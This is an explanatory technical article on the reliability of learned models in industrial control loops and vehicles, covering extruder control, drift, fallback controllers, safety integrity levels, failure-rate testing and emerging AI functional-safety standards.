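# Industrially graded AI: reliability requirements, retraining delays and fallback control in factories and vehicles

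## Learned models in control loops, and what happens when conditions change

Industrial-grade AI, or industrially graded AI, is an informal label for artificial intelligence that is reliable and robust enough for continuous use in industry. Reliability is the probability that a system does its required job for a stated time under stated conditions. Robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when its inputs or surroundings differ from those in its training data. Most of this AI consists of learned models, which are programs, such as neural networks, whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by engineers. Factories use them to choose process temperatures, inspect parts and steer robots, and vehicles use them to recognise the road and drive along it.

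A learned model works well while conditions resemble its training data, but conditions in factories and on roads don't stay the same for long. When materials, tools, weather or seasons change, the model's outputs get worse, and a corrected model may take hours, weeks or months to arrive. Few plants can stand idle that long, so a fallback controller has to run the machine in the meantime.

### The control loop

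In a control loop, a sensor measures a quantity, a controller compares the measurement with the desired value (the setpoint) and computes a correction, and an actuator such as a motor or heater applies it. The sensor then measures the result, and the loop repeats.

A plastics extrusion line makes pipe, film, sheet or tube. A rotating screw carries plastic pellets along a heated barrel, where the heaters and the mechanical work of the screw melt them, as Abeykoon (2016) explains in *Single Screw Extrusion Control*. The screw then forces the melt through a die, the opening that shapes the product. If the line pulls the product away at a steady speed, more melt per second makes a thicker part. The part's dimensions therefore depend on the flow through the die, which depends on the temperature and pressure of the melt. The operator influences both through the heaters and the screw speed.

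Small disturbances matter in extrusion. In *Design of a feedback control system for real-time control of flow*, Previdi, Savaresi and Panarotto (2006) ran polypropylene through an extruder for 25 minutes without feedback. The melt temperature varied by about 5% and the pressure by about 20%, but the flow varied by 50%. Good products need the flow to stay within 5%, and precise ones need 1% or better.

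The flow could not be measured directly, so the control loops use temperature and pressure instead. Seven inner loops each hold one heater zone at its setpoint. An outer loop measures the melt temperature near the die and adjusts those seven setpoints, while a separate loop holds the pressure by changing the screw speed. After a change of command, the pressure settles in about 4 seconds and the temperature in about 30 minutes.

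All of these loops use PID controllers. A PID controller adds up three corrections, one in proportion to the present error, one to the sum of the error over time and one to its rate of change:

u = k_p·e + k_i·∫e dt + k_d·de/dt

Here e is the error, u is the command to the actuator, and an engineer tunes the three constants k. The sum over time keeps growing while any error remains, so the process can only settle where the error is zero. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers were of this type. However, Åström and Hägglund (2011), in *Auto-tuners for PID Controllers*, write that ample evidence shows many manually tuned PID controllers work poorly.

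A loop also controls only what its sensor measures. The SPE Extrusion Division's *Extruder controls* (2019) points out that a barrel zone that stays within one degree Fahrenheit of its setpoint is well controlled at the thermocouple, but not necessarily across the whole zone. Most extruders hold barrel temperatures and screw speed steady, and Abeykoon found few control methods that respond to the actual quality of the melt. This is one reason to use learned models, which can relate many indirect readings to the quality of the part.

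### Four places for a learned model

A model can sit further from the machine or closer to it, and its position largely determines what a wrong output costs.

A learned model is furthest from the control loop when it only advises a person. At the plastics company REHAU, operators regulate extrusion pressure through eight adjustable parameters whose effects are highly non-linear. *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022) treats this as a task for a self-learning system that explains its suggestions. IIoT World's *What Makes Industrial AI Trustworthy?* reports that Bosch has an assistant that gives technicians the documented knowledge of the company's most experienced engineers when a line stops. A person can reject such advice before it affects the machine, but this protection weakens with use because an operator who has followed a hundred good suggestions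 may not check the next one carefully.

A model can instead choose the setpoints for a conventional controller. For example, it picks the barrel temperature, and PID loops bring the barrel to it. Control engineers already use high-level controllers to pass setpoints to PID loops, so a learned model fits in without much rebuilding. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a manufacturing system of this kind. The PID loops keep the machine stable, and engineers can forbid setpoints outside a fixed range. But a PID loop will hold a wrong setpoint as precisely as a right one. If the temperature takes half an hour to settle, the line may make a lot of scrap before anyone sees the mistake, and it needs about another half hour to recover. According to IIoT World, a panel of manufacturers called the step from advice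 to automated decisions "a different game" that demands more validation.

When a model acts directly on a machine, there is no conventional control loop between its output and the motor. If a network directly sets an extruder's screw speed, for example, a bad command affects the melt pressure within seconds, too quickly for an operator to step in, and excess pressure can damage the extruder. The same kind of error in a robot arm can move the arm into whatever is next to it. The remaining safeguard is protection that works independently of the model. For extruders, the manufacturer Davis-Standard describes shut-down alarms on important process variables and an emergency stop.

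Those last devices perform safety functions, whose failure would directly raise the risk of harm. On an extrusion line they normally use no learned model, but one would be involved if, for example, a camera system had to recognise a hand near the rollers and stop the machine. If the model misses the hand, nothing else may prevent the injury. Such a fault can also stay hidden for years because the safety function isn't triggered in normal operation, whereas a bad setpoint eventually affects the product. The standard IEC 61508 therefore defines four safety integrity levels, which limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously.

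In an automated vehicle, the same loop runs through perception, planning and control. Perception turns camera, radar and laser data into a description of lanes, vehicles and people. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands. A learned planner resembles the model that chooses setpoints, because a conventional steering controller will follow the path it is given even if that path is bad. A learned controller issues the commands directly. Perception takes the place of the sensor, and its errors affect both planning and control, since a planner cannot steer around a pedestrian who is missing from the description. Cars also span the factory scale, from lane-departure warnings that only alert the driver to emergency brakes that act without driver input. Some developers train a single network to go from camera image to driving command,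 which removes the intermediate results that an engineer could otherwise check.

### "Industrial-grade" as a supplier's phrase

Industrial suppliers use the phrase "industrial-grade AI" mainly to distinguish their products from chatbots and other consumer software, as in Siemens' *How Industrial AI is Different and Why the Distinction Matters*. Their reason is that industrial failures can cause physical harm. In Express Computer's *From Electricity to AI*, Siemens technology head Dirk Didascalou says that nobody can reset a machine that is hitting a wall, and that hitting a person is worse.

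Definitions of industrial-grade AI vary. Siemens' *Applying AI to industry part 2* requires AI to be explainable, trustworthy and reliable. In Hospodářské noviny's *Průmyslová AI není chatbot*, Siemens sales director Tomáš Froněk lists determinism (the same input must give the same output), robustness under unusual conditions and explainability. Bosch adds that the AI must use data with a consistent meaning across systems. Sunil Mathur, the head of Siemens in India, sets the strictest requirement, saying in Business Today's *Beyond the AI hype* that 95% accuracy is not enough and that industrial AI has to be 100% right.

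These statements are weak engineering requirements. A deterministic model can give the same wrong answer every time, and no finite test can show that a model is always right. The only limit they give on failures per hour or year of operation is zero, which is unattainable. "Industrial-grade" does not refer to a standard or certificate, so a buyer still has to ask which tests the supplier ran and under which conditions. Siemens itself wrote, while the EU's AI Act was still pending, that methods for verification and certification needed more discussion.

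### Drift

Robustness appears in several of these lists because a model's surroundings change after its training. Drift is a change over time in the model's inputs, X, or in the relation between those inputs and the correct outputs, Y. *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments* (Jourdan, Sen and colleagues, 2021) describes drift as a difference between the joint distribution P(X, Y) during operation and the one during training. Since P(X, Y) = P(X)·P(Y | X), either factor can change. Researchers call a change in the inputs, P(X), virtual drift or data drift, and a change in the relation, P(Y | X), real drift or concept drift (*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, 2023).

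The extruder makes the difference concrete. Previdi and colleagues use an approximate formula in which, for a given die, the flow Q varies with the melt pressure P and temperature T as

Q ∝ (P / (A·e^(−B·T)))^(1/n)

where A, B and n describe how the particular plastic flows. For polypropylene at 200 °C and 20 bar, a 1% rise in temperature increases the flow by nearly 4%, and a 1% rise in pressure by about 3%. Now suppose that a model has learned to predict the flow from T and P. In a hot summer the line may run at temperatures that were rare in the training data. The formula still holds, but the model only ever fitted the region where it had data and may be wrong outside it. These are changed inputs. When a new lot of pellets arrives, A, B and n change, and the same temperature and pressure now give a different flow. Every reading can look normal while the model is wrong, because the relation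 has changed. Wear in the die has the same effect by way of its geometry.

Factories have many such causes, and they act at different speeds. Material lots cause sudden jumps, according to Gu and colleagues, while tools wear continuously and then change abruptly at maintenance. An extrusion specialist says in Plastics Engineering's *Precision Production* (2023) that even the material's dryness and the consistency of the pellet size can affect the product. Seasonal changes recur, so last summer's data may be useful again. Some changes are deliberate. At the Siemens electronics plant in Erlangen, the circuit boards vary with each configuration, and cash.ch's *Siemens und Nvidia wollen Fabriken automatisieren* reports that production used to stop for several hours each time while staff trained the optical inspection system to recognize a good board.

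Sensor faults can be hard to detect in a closed loop because the controller compensates for the false reading. If a thermocouple begins to read three degrees too low, the PID controller heats the barrel until the reading returns to its setpoint. The plastic is then three degrees too hot, but a check on the inputs alone would find nothing unusual in that channel.

Both kinds of change also occur on roads. Fog, snow or a new traffic sign design can produce camera images unlike those in the training data. On a wet road, the images may be familiar, but the car needs more distance to stop with the same brake command. Construction can cause both changes at once. Cones and barriers make the scene unusual, and temporary markings override permanent lines that are still visible.

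The remedy depends on what changed. If the inputs changed, the old data are still correct, and engineers need to add examples from the new region. If the relation between inputs and outputs changed, some of the old data are misleading, and the model needs fresh measurements of correct outputs. It is often hard to tell which change has occurred. *Passive learning to address nonstationarity in virtual flow metering applications* (2022), on models that estimate a flow rate from other measurements, notes that the two can occur together and that the output values alone are not enough to tell them apart. Not all drift makes a model less accurate. According to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, the link between real drift and a model's error depends heavily on the type of model and the setup.

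However, models can become much less accurate if they are not retrained. Jourdan and colleagues took 36 months of recordings from 16 gas sensors on an industrial test rig, trained common types of model on half of the data from the first 10 months to recognise which of six gases was present, and tested them on the remaining 26 months. All of the models, including neural networks, lost substantial accuracy over time. The study used one dataset and a recognition task with no machine to control, and the sensors aged while outside influences also changed, so it does not give a general rate of decay. It does show that a good score on held-out data from the training period is a poor guide to accuracy over the following year.

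A model inside a control loop can also cause drift itself. *Offline accuracy is not enough* (2026) examines a neural network that estimates the velocity of a simulated fluid from wall sensors so that a controller can counteract the motion. Once the network was in the loop, its errors altered the flow, taking it outside the training data. Stabilizing the loop did not remove this mismatch, but retraining on data from the altered flow restored the statistical match. Retraining was easy because the simulation recorded the true velocity at every control cycle. Correct answers are harder to obtain on an extruder, where nobody can measure the flow directly.

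### The operating cycle

A plant that relies on a learned model therefore goes through a repeated cycle of operation, drift, detection, fallback, retraining, testing and return to service. On the extrusion line, the drift might begin with a new lot of pellets. The model keeps choosing setpoints that suited the old lot, and the parts slowly go out of tolerance. Once a monitor or an operator detects the problem, the PID loops keep running with setpoints from an engineer's recipe. Engineers collect data on the new material, retrain the model and test it before letting it choose the setpoints again.

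Most of the risk and cost in this cycle arises in two intervals. The first is between drift and detection, when the machine runs on wrong outputs without anyone knowing. The second is between the switch to the fallback and the model's return, which includes all the time for data collection, retraining and testing. During this second interval, the plant depends on a controller that may be safe but slower or more wasteful. Conditions can change again during that time, so a model trained on Monday's pellets may go back to a line that is already using the next lot.

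## How reliable a model must be, and what testing can prove

Before a plant lets a retrained model choose setpoints again, someone must decide whether it is reliable enough. A data scientist usually cites the share of correct outputs on a test set. A safety engineer asks for dangerous failures per hour, and a production manager wants to know how much product will be out of tolerance. These are different quantities in different units, and a good value for one implies little about the others.

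### What industry measures

Accuracy per decision is the share of outputs that are correct. If an inspection model sorts 9,990 of 10,000 circuit boards correctly, its accuracy is 99.9%. This figure does not measure how often the model makes decisions or how much harm each error does.

The dangerous failure rate is the average number of times per hour that a function fails in a way that could lead to harm. Some protective functions, such as shutting down an extruder when its pressure is too high, are idle most of the time. For these, engineers use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function fails when it is needed.

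Availability is the share of time a system can do its job. A model that works for 28 days and spends two days out of service for retraining has an availability of 28/30, or 93%. High availability can conflict with safety, because a monitor that stops the machine at every doubtful reading prevents accidents but also stops production.

Process capability (Cpk) describes the product. It is the distance from the process mean μ to the nearer specification limit, divided by three standard deviations σ:

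Cpk = min(USL − μ, μ − LSL) / (3σ)

USL and LSL are the upper and lower specification limits. If a pipe wall must be between 2.7 and 3.3 mm thick, and the line produces a mean of 3.1 mm with a standard deviation of 0.05 mm, the nearer limit is 0.2 mm away and Cpk is 0.2/0.15, or 1.33. With normally distributed thickness, about 32 measurements in a million exceed the upper limit. If a new lot of pellets then moves the mean to 3.2 mm, Cpk falls to 0.67 and 2.3% of the pipe is too thick, although the spread is unchanged. A high Cpk does not show that a process is safe, because an extruder can make excellent pipe for a year before one bad screw-speed command drives the pressure too high.

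### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by one of two failure measures, depending on how often the function has to act. According to HSE, the British safety regulator, a low-demand function acts no more than once a year, and engineers state its probability of failure on demand. For functions that act more often or continuously, they state the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

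| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) | Hourly limit as a time between failures | Probability of failure on demand (low demand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | 10⁻² to under 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | 10⁻³ to under 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years | 10⁻⁴ to under 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to under 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years | 10⁻⁵ to under 10⁻⁴ |

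According to the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, SIL 1 in low-demand mode allows at most one dangerous failure in 10 demands, and SIL 4 at most one in 10,000. The required level depends on what the function protects. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff of the train manufacturer Alstom, gives the Copenhagen Metro as an example. Its speed control and its interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, are SIL 4, while its vehicle door control is SIL 3.

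The limit applies to the whole chain from sensor to actuator. According to a Schneider Electric manual, engineers add the hourly failure rates of all the parts, and the total must stay under the limit. Suppose a camera system that stops the rollers of an extrusion line must meet SIL 2, which allows fewer than 10 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. If the camera accounts for 2 × 10⁻⁷, the relay for 1 × 10⁻⁷ and the brake for 3 × 10⁻⁷, less than 4 × 10⁻⁷ remains for the model that recognises a hand.

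These calculations work well for hardware, because manufacturers can count how often identical relays or valves fail. Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a guide to the machinery version of the standard, applies the hourly limits to random hardware failures. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that methods based on random failures do not suit learned models. Software fails systematically, so a fault remains until someone changes the design. Developers of ordinary software therefore follow stricter methods for each higher SIL instead of measuring a failure rate. Khlaaf adds that many of these methods, including formal proofs of correctness, do not apply to learned models, because engineers design how such a model learns, not what it learns.

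A failure rate is still meaningful for a learned model, but it depends on the model's surroundings as well as the model. If glare from a window hides a hand from the camera, the model may miss the hand every time. The failure rate then depends on how often the sun shines through that window, so it won't apply to a plant with different windows.

### From accuracy to failures per hour

A model that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. At 99.9% accuracy, 36 of them are wrong, and at 99% accuracy, 360 are. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy and conclude that this falls short of the tolerable hazard rates in the SIL table.

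However, accuracy and hazard rates are not directly comparable, because only some errors are dangerous:

dangerous failures per hour = decisions per hour × (1 − accuracy) × dangerous share of errors

Most errors do no harm. A model may stop the machine when nobody is near it, which interrupts production but injures no one. A wrong heater command that lasts a tenth of a second barely changes the barrel temperature, and a fixed limit may reject an extreme setpoint before it reaches the heater. But a model that makes 36 errors an hour would meet the SIL 2 limit only if fewer than one error in 36 million were dangerous. A test set alone cannot establish this share, because whether an error is dangerous depends on the machine and on where people stand.

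Multiplying the miss rates of single frames can produce such low rates, but the result is valid only if the misses are independent. Suppose a camera watches an area where somebody is always present, the model misses the person in one frame out of 1,000, and only five misses in a row are dangerous. If the misses were independent, the probability of five in a row would be 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. At 36,000 frames an hour, this would happen about once in three million years.

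But successive frames show nearly the same scene. If the model misses a person crouching in shadow, it will probably miss the same person a tenth of a second later. Suppose the chance of another miss after a miss is 90%. The model is still 99.9% accurate and still makes 36 errors an hour, but they now form 3.6 episodes averaging ten frames each. About two thirds of these episodes last five frames or more, so the dangerous event happens more than twice an hour.

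Errors also accumulate over the steps of a task. A robot that completes each of 20 independent steps 99% of the time finishes the whole task only 82% of the time. For similar reasons, Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, distinguishes a robot's demonstrated capability from its reliability in use, and chooses action sequences by their estimated chance of success as a whole.

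Accuracy looks better for low-demand functions. If a model recognises a hand in 99.5% of emergencies, it fails on 0.5% of demands, which is inside the SIL 2 band. This figure is meaningful only if the test images resemble real emergencies, in which the posture, clothing or lighting may be unusual. Even then, the function would not qualify for SIL 2 on this figure alone, because IEC 61508 also has requirements for the design process and for redundancy.

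### The rule of three

Suppose that a model runs for N hours without a dangerous failure. If such failures happen independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in N hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λN)

When a test produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate λ is the rate at which that result would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−λN) = 0.05 gives λ = −ln(0.05)/N = 2.996/N, or about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

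Showing that a failure rate is below one per million hours, the SIL 2 limit, therefore takes about 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years on one machine. The SIL 1 limit takes 34 years, and the SIL 4 limit takes about 34,000 years. If one failure happens during the test, the bound rises from 3/N to about 4.7/N, and the SIL 2 test grows to 541 years. A looser limit, such as the one failure per 10,000 driving hours proposed for automated vehicles, takes about 30,000 failure-free hours.

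For functions that work on demand, the same calculation uses trials instead of hours. About 300 successful trials in a row support a failure probability below 1%, and 3,000 support one below 0.1%. A plant could run 300 trials with a dummy hand in a few days, but if every trial uses the same dummy and the same lamp, the results provide little evidence about other conditions.

The rule also assumes that the rate stays constant and that somebody notices every failure. Drift breaks the first assumption, so a summer record without failures may not apply to the winter.

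### Ways to reduce the testing

A thousand extruders that run the same model around the clock together accumulate 3 million hours in 125 days. Those hours still have to cover the relevant materials and seasons, and if every extruder uses pellets from one supplier, they give little evidence about another supplier's. Collecting the evidence also exposes the plants to the risk of running an unproven model. They can avoid this risk if the old controller runs the machines while the model computes outputs that are not applied, but such a trial cannot show how the model's own errors would change the process and push it outside the training data.

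Simulation can run faster than real time and can include events that would be too dangerous to stage. But the failure rate it produces applies to the simulated machine, and a simulator omits whatever its developers did not know or could not model. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) found this concern in the literature on industrial robots, particularly for models that work from camera images. Simulation is therefore more useful for finding failures than for proving that there are none.

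Bayesian statistics lets engineers count earlier evidence by combining a prior estimate of the failure rate with the test results. If the prior is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/T, the 95% bound after N failure-free hours is about 3/(T + N), so the prior counts as T additional failure-free hours. An engineer who can justify T = 2 million hours needs only 1 million hours of new testing for the SIL 2 limit, but two thirds of the evidence depends on the claim that earlier experience applies to this model in this plant.

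The most practical approach is usually to share the requirement between the model and a conventional safeguard. Suppose that dangerous pressure may occur at most once per million hours, and that an independent pressure shutdown fails on one demand in 100. The model may then cause excess pressure once in 10,000 hours:

10⁻⁴ per hour × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per hour

Supporting this looser limit takes 30,000 failure-free hours, which 30 machines together reach in six weeks. The multiplication is valid only if the model and the shutdown fail independently. If they read the same pressure sensor, a single fault can disable both.

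A better safeguard relaxes the requirement on the model only up to a point. If the shutdown failed on only one demand in 1,000, multiplying that probability by the demand rate would seem to let the model cause excess pressure once in 1,000 hours. But the calculation would not apply, because almost nine demands a year is too many for a low-demand function. Engineers would have to assess the shutdown by its failure rate per hour instead.

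### Why a new version weakens the old evidence

This evidence applies only to the version of the model that produced it, because retraining can change every parameter of a neural network, including those behind outputs that were correct before. If a company retrains the model every month to keep it up to date, each version runs for at most 720,000 hours in total across the company's thousand extruders. Even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 4.2 per million hours, which is too high for SIL 2.

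Two versions of a model can have equal test scores without being equivalent. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) evaluated more than 500 models on real-world tasks and found that accuracy on familiar data was largely independent of four other reliability properties. The paper's explanation is that modern networks have so many adjustable parameters that good accuracy does not determine the rest of their behaviour. The study excluded models that keep learning during operation, because these need either a new assessment after every change or a guarantee for the learning process itself.

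Some evidence from the old model still applies to the new one. Engineers can replay recorded situations, including every known failure, and compare the two models' outputs. This shows whether old errors have returned, but it can miss new errors in situations that nobody has recorded. The record of a separate safeguard remains valid as long as the new model does not trigger it more often.

### How engineers measure robustness

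Noise and corruption tests change the inputs by known amounts and measure the model's accuracy at each one. For a model that finds faulty welds in images, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe an operating domain with a permitted range of brightness, rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to 5 mm. A tester could rotate every image in steps of 5 degrees and record the accuracy at each angle. The worst angle matters more than the average, because a badly mounted camera produces the same angle all day. These tests cover only the changes that testers think of, and testing combinations, such as a dark and rotated image, quickly multiplies the number of cases.

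A worst-case guarantee covers every change up to a certain size. It is a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a wrong output. For a model f and an input x, a certificate is a number c such that

for all δ with ‖δ‖ < c: f(x + δ) = f(x)

Here δ is the change to the input and ‖δ‖ is its size. One way to obtain c is to limit the model's Lipschitz constant K, the most that an output can change per unit of change in the input. Suppose a classifier's scores for "good weld" and "faulty weld" differ by 0.6, and each score can change by at most K = 1 per unit of change in the input. A change of size s can lower the higher score by at most s and raise the lower one by at most s, so the decision cannot flip while s is below 0.3.

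Attacks give an upper bound on the true limit. If an attacker finds a change of size 0.5 that flips the decision, the true limit for this input lies between 0.3 and 0.5. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest switching to a fallback or to human judgement when the certified limit is too small.

The guarantee shows only that the output stays the same near a given input, and that output may be wrong to begin with. It also has to cover changes large enough to matter in practice. Fog or a new alloy can alter thousands of pixels at once and exceed any limit that engineers can certify.

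To test a model on shifted data, engineers train it on real data from some material lots, machines or months and test it on real data from others. A random split would put nearly identical samples from the same lot into both sets and make the model look more robust than it is. Shifted data are realistic, but they only represent shifts that have already happened somewhere.

Corso and colleagues combine several such measures by scoring a model from 0 to 1 on each of five properties and averaging the results. The properties are: accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on shifted data, resistance to adversarial changes, the quality of the model's confidence estimates and the ability to recognise inputs outside the operating domain. More training data, combinations of several models and fine-tuning of large pretrained models all raised this average. For industrial use, the average can be misleading,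 since a model with four perfect scores and no resistance to adversarial changes would still reach 0.8.

### Confidence estimates under drift

Many models report a confidence with each output. If that confidence were trustworthy, a plant could accept the high-confidence outputs and send the rest to a person. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of its outputs with 90% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of outputs with similar confidence. If a model is 95% confident about each of 200 parts and gets 150 right, the gap for that group is 95% − 75%, or 20 percentage points.

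In their 2021 gas-sensor study, Jourdan and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence remains useful under drift. They compared each model's calibration on held-out data from the training period with its calibration on data from later months. They included support vector machines, decision trees, nearest-neighbour models, random forests and neural networks, with three ways of estimating a network's confidence. They repeated each experiment ten times with different random seeds.

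All the models were well calibrated on data from the training period but much worse calibrated on later data. The results also varied more between repetitions, so good calibration before drift did not predict good calibration afterwards. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, held up best. Their confidence fell with their accuracy, while several other models stayed confident as they got worse. The study suggests that each tree overfits to different details, so the trees disagree more on unfamiliar data and their average confidence drops.

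This is an old result from fairly small models, including a network with three hidden layers. Corso and colleagues later tested far more models and also found that combining models improved overall reliability. Recent work on robots relies less on the model's confidence estimates. Agia's monitors check for inconsistent behaviour and a lack of progress in the task, and can be trained without examples of failures.

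### Robot foundation models against industrial criteria

Robot foundation models learn from data on many tasks or types of robot, so engineers can adapt them to a new task with little extra work. This makes them attractive to factories that change products often. Kube and colleagues, who work at Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, assessed 324 such models for handling objects. Their 149 criteria, derived from the literature on industrial robots, cover eleven areas, including safety, precision, real-time operation and integration.

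The best model, Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, scored 0.12, meeting 18 of the 149 criteria. It met 44% of the criteria for adaptability but none for precision, real-time performance or integration. Only 3.4% of the models met at least one safety criterion. Sirius-Fleet, which predicts anomalies and lets human experts intervene, met the most safety criteria, at 22%.

In the assessment, a large language model, GPT-5.1, read each paper and judged one criterion at a time, with instructions to answer no unless the paper gave clear evidence. As a check, an expert independently rated three of the papers. The two agreed on 96.6% of 447 judgements, but the expert had accepted only 31 criteria, so a program that always answered no would have agreed 93% of the time. GPT-5.1 accepted 1.9% of the criteria that the expert rejected and missed 22.6% of those that the expert accepted, so the scores are probably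 somewhat low.

The scores also measure what the papers cover rather than how the robots perform. A model loses points if its developers did not write about logging or emergency stops, even if a factory could add them. A score of 0.12 is not a failure rate, and a model that scored 1 would still need the hours of testing that its safety function requires. The survey is better evidence of what researchers work on. Of the 324 papers, 81% contained material relevant to real-time safety reactions, but only one met that criterion.

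## Standards and laws for industrial plants and machines

Engineers analyze what can go wrong with a machine to determine the safety integrity level that a function must meet. IEC 61508 sets out the general method. Other standards adapt it to machines and robots, and European law determines when an outside body must check the result.

### From hazard to evidence

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. According to ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the IEC 61508 series recognises an order of priority for reducing risk. Designers first try to make the design itself safe, then add guards and protective devices, and finally inform users of the remaining risk. Safety functions belong to the second step, so engineers specify one only for a hazard they could not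 eliminate through design.

The work starts with a hazard analysis, which lists the events that could cause harm and estimates how likely and how severe each one is. On an extrusion line, a heater that stays on can overheat the plastic until it decomposes and catches fire. Suppose engineers expect such overheating once every two years with the ordinary controls alone, and the company tolerates it at most once in 1,000 years. A safety function that cuts the heater power above 250 °C may then fail on at most one demand in 500:

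0.001 per year / 0.5 per year = 0.002

This probability is in the SIL 2 band for functions that rarely have to act.

The engineers then have to show that the function achieves it. If faults that only a test reveals arise at a rate λ and a technician tests the function every T hours, a fault remains for half an interval on average, and the average probability of failure on demand is

PFD ≈ λ·T / 2

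If the sensor, relay and contactor together develop 4 × 10⁻⁷ hidden faults per hour, a yearly test (T = 8,760 hours) gives an average probability of failure on demand of 0.00175, which meets the company's target. Testing every two years gives 0.0035, which is still within SIL 2 but misses the target.

Such figures cover only random hardware failures. For software, IEC 61508 requires a controlled development process, in which engineers write down each requirement, implement it, test it and keep records that link the requirement to its code and tests. An assessor can then trace any line of code to its requirement. For a program that switches off the heater, the requirement is one sentence, the code is one comparison, and tests at 249 °C and 251 °C check the temperature limit.

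Machine builders mostly use two standards derived from the same ideas. IEC 62061 keeps the integrity levels but stops at SIL 3. ISO 13849-1 has five performance levels, from a to e, and its hourly failure limits for levels d and e match those of SIL 2 and SIL 3. To find the required level, engineers ask how severe the injury would be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. If a worker often reaches near rollers, could lose a hand in them, and would have no time to pull back, the required level is e. If the rollers turned slowly enough for the worker to react, level d would be sufficient.

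### Why a learned model fits badly

The camera system must stop the rollers when a hand is within 20 cm. That requirement is clear, but nobody can write down which patterns of pixels are a hand, so the training images take the place of that specification. If none of them shows a blue glove, no reviewer can find that gap by reading the program, and no single parameter of the network corresponds to gloves.

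TR 5469 describes learned functions as driven less by specifications and more by observation of data. It lists several problems for testing, including the lack of a specification, limited test coverage, drift and the difficulty of separating one behaviour of a model from the rest. In ordinary software, an engineer can often correct one function and show that the others are unchanged, but retraining a network to recognise blue gloves may change how it responds to bare hands.

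More data can also make a model worse at handling rare but real events because, as ISO/IEC point out, each new batch of common examples gives such examples more weight in training. A factory camera records thousands of hours of normal work for each emergency, so engineers have to select the training data deliberately.

Some models fitted to data do not have these problems. According to TR 5469, it is possible to show that a model is compatible with functional safety requirements when a known physical relationship connects its inputs and outputs. For example, the flow formula for an extruder has only three fitted constants for each plastic, and an engineer can check each one against laboratory measurements. An engineer could not do this for a neural network that predicts the same flow from fifty sensor readings.

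When TR 5469 appeared in January 2024, the established functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some of them explicitly prohibited it.

### TR 5469 and its successor

TR 5469 distinguishes three uses of AI, and the evidence a plant needs is very different for each. A model can be part of a safety function, as in the camera system, where its errors can directly cause an injury. A model can also control equipment that conventional safety functions protect, and most of the evidence then concerns those safety functions. Finally, engineers can use AI to design or develop a safety function, for example to write part of its code. The finished function may contain no learned model, but someone still has to find any mistakes the AI made.

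The report also sorts AI technology into three classes according to how well existing functional safety standards can cover it. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under those standards. Class II technology does not fully fit them, but additional methods can compensate. For Class III, no sufficient methods are yet known. The report ranks risk qualitatively by combining the class with the technology's effect on the system. A neural network that only drafts test cases therefore ranks lower in risk than the same network deciding when to stop a machine.

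TR 5469 offers information and sets no requirements, so a supplier cannot claim to comply with it in the way that a supplier complies with IEC 61508. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set some. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it, because neither community covers the subject alone. The document has three parts:

- Part 1 contains the requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page, describes it as a document to use together with the applicable functional safety standards. ISO and IEC registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* as a project in May 2024.
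- Part 2 contains guidance, and ISO and IEC registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 2* on the same day.
- Part 3 contains examples of application. The comment period on the committee draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026.

A committee draft is a text on which national standards bodies comment, and its content can still change considerably.

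### A learned setpoint controller with a temperature trip

A learned model behind conventional protection is the easiest of the three uses to justify. On the extrusion line, suppose a model chooses the barrel temperature, normally about 200 °C. The control program accepts only setpoints between 180 and 230 °C, and PID loops hold the barrel at the chosen value. A separate trip cuts the heater power at 250 °C. It has its own thermocouple, relay and contactor in the power supply. It is hard-wired, meaning that an electrical circuit triggers it without any software, and the heaters stay off until a person resets it.

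| Fault | Response of the trip | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses 400 °C and the setpoint limit also fails | Cuts the power at 250 °C | No fire, but the line stops |
| The control thermocouple reads 60 °C too low | Cuts the power, because its own thermocouple reads correctly | No fire, but the line stops |
| The ordinary heater contactor sticks closed | Cuts the power through its own contactor | No fire, but the line stops |
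| The model chooses 205 °C when 200 °C is correct | None | Flow rises by about 10% and the pipe is too thick |
| The model chooses 150 °C and the setpoint limit also fails | None | The plastic is too stiff or solid, and the screw or die may break |

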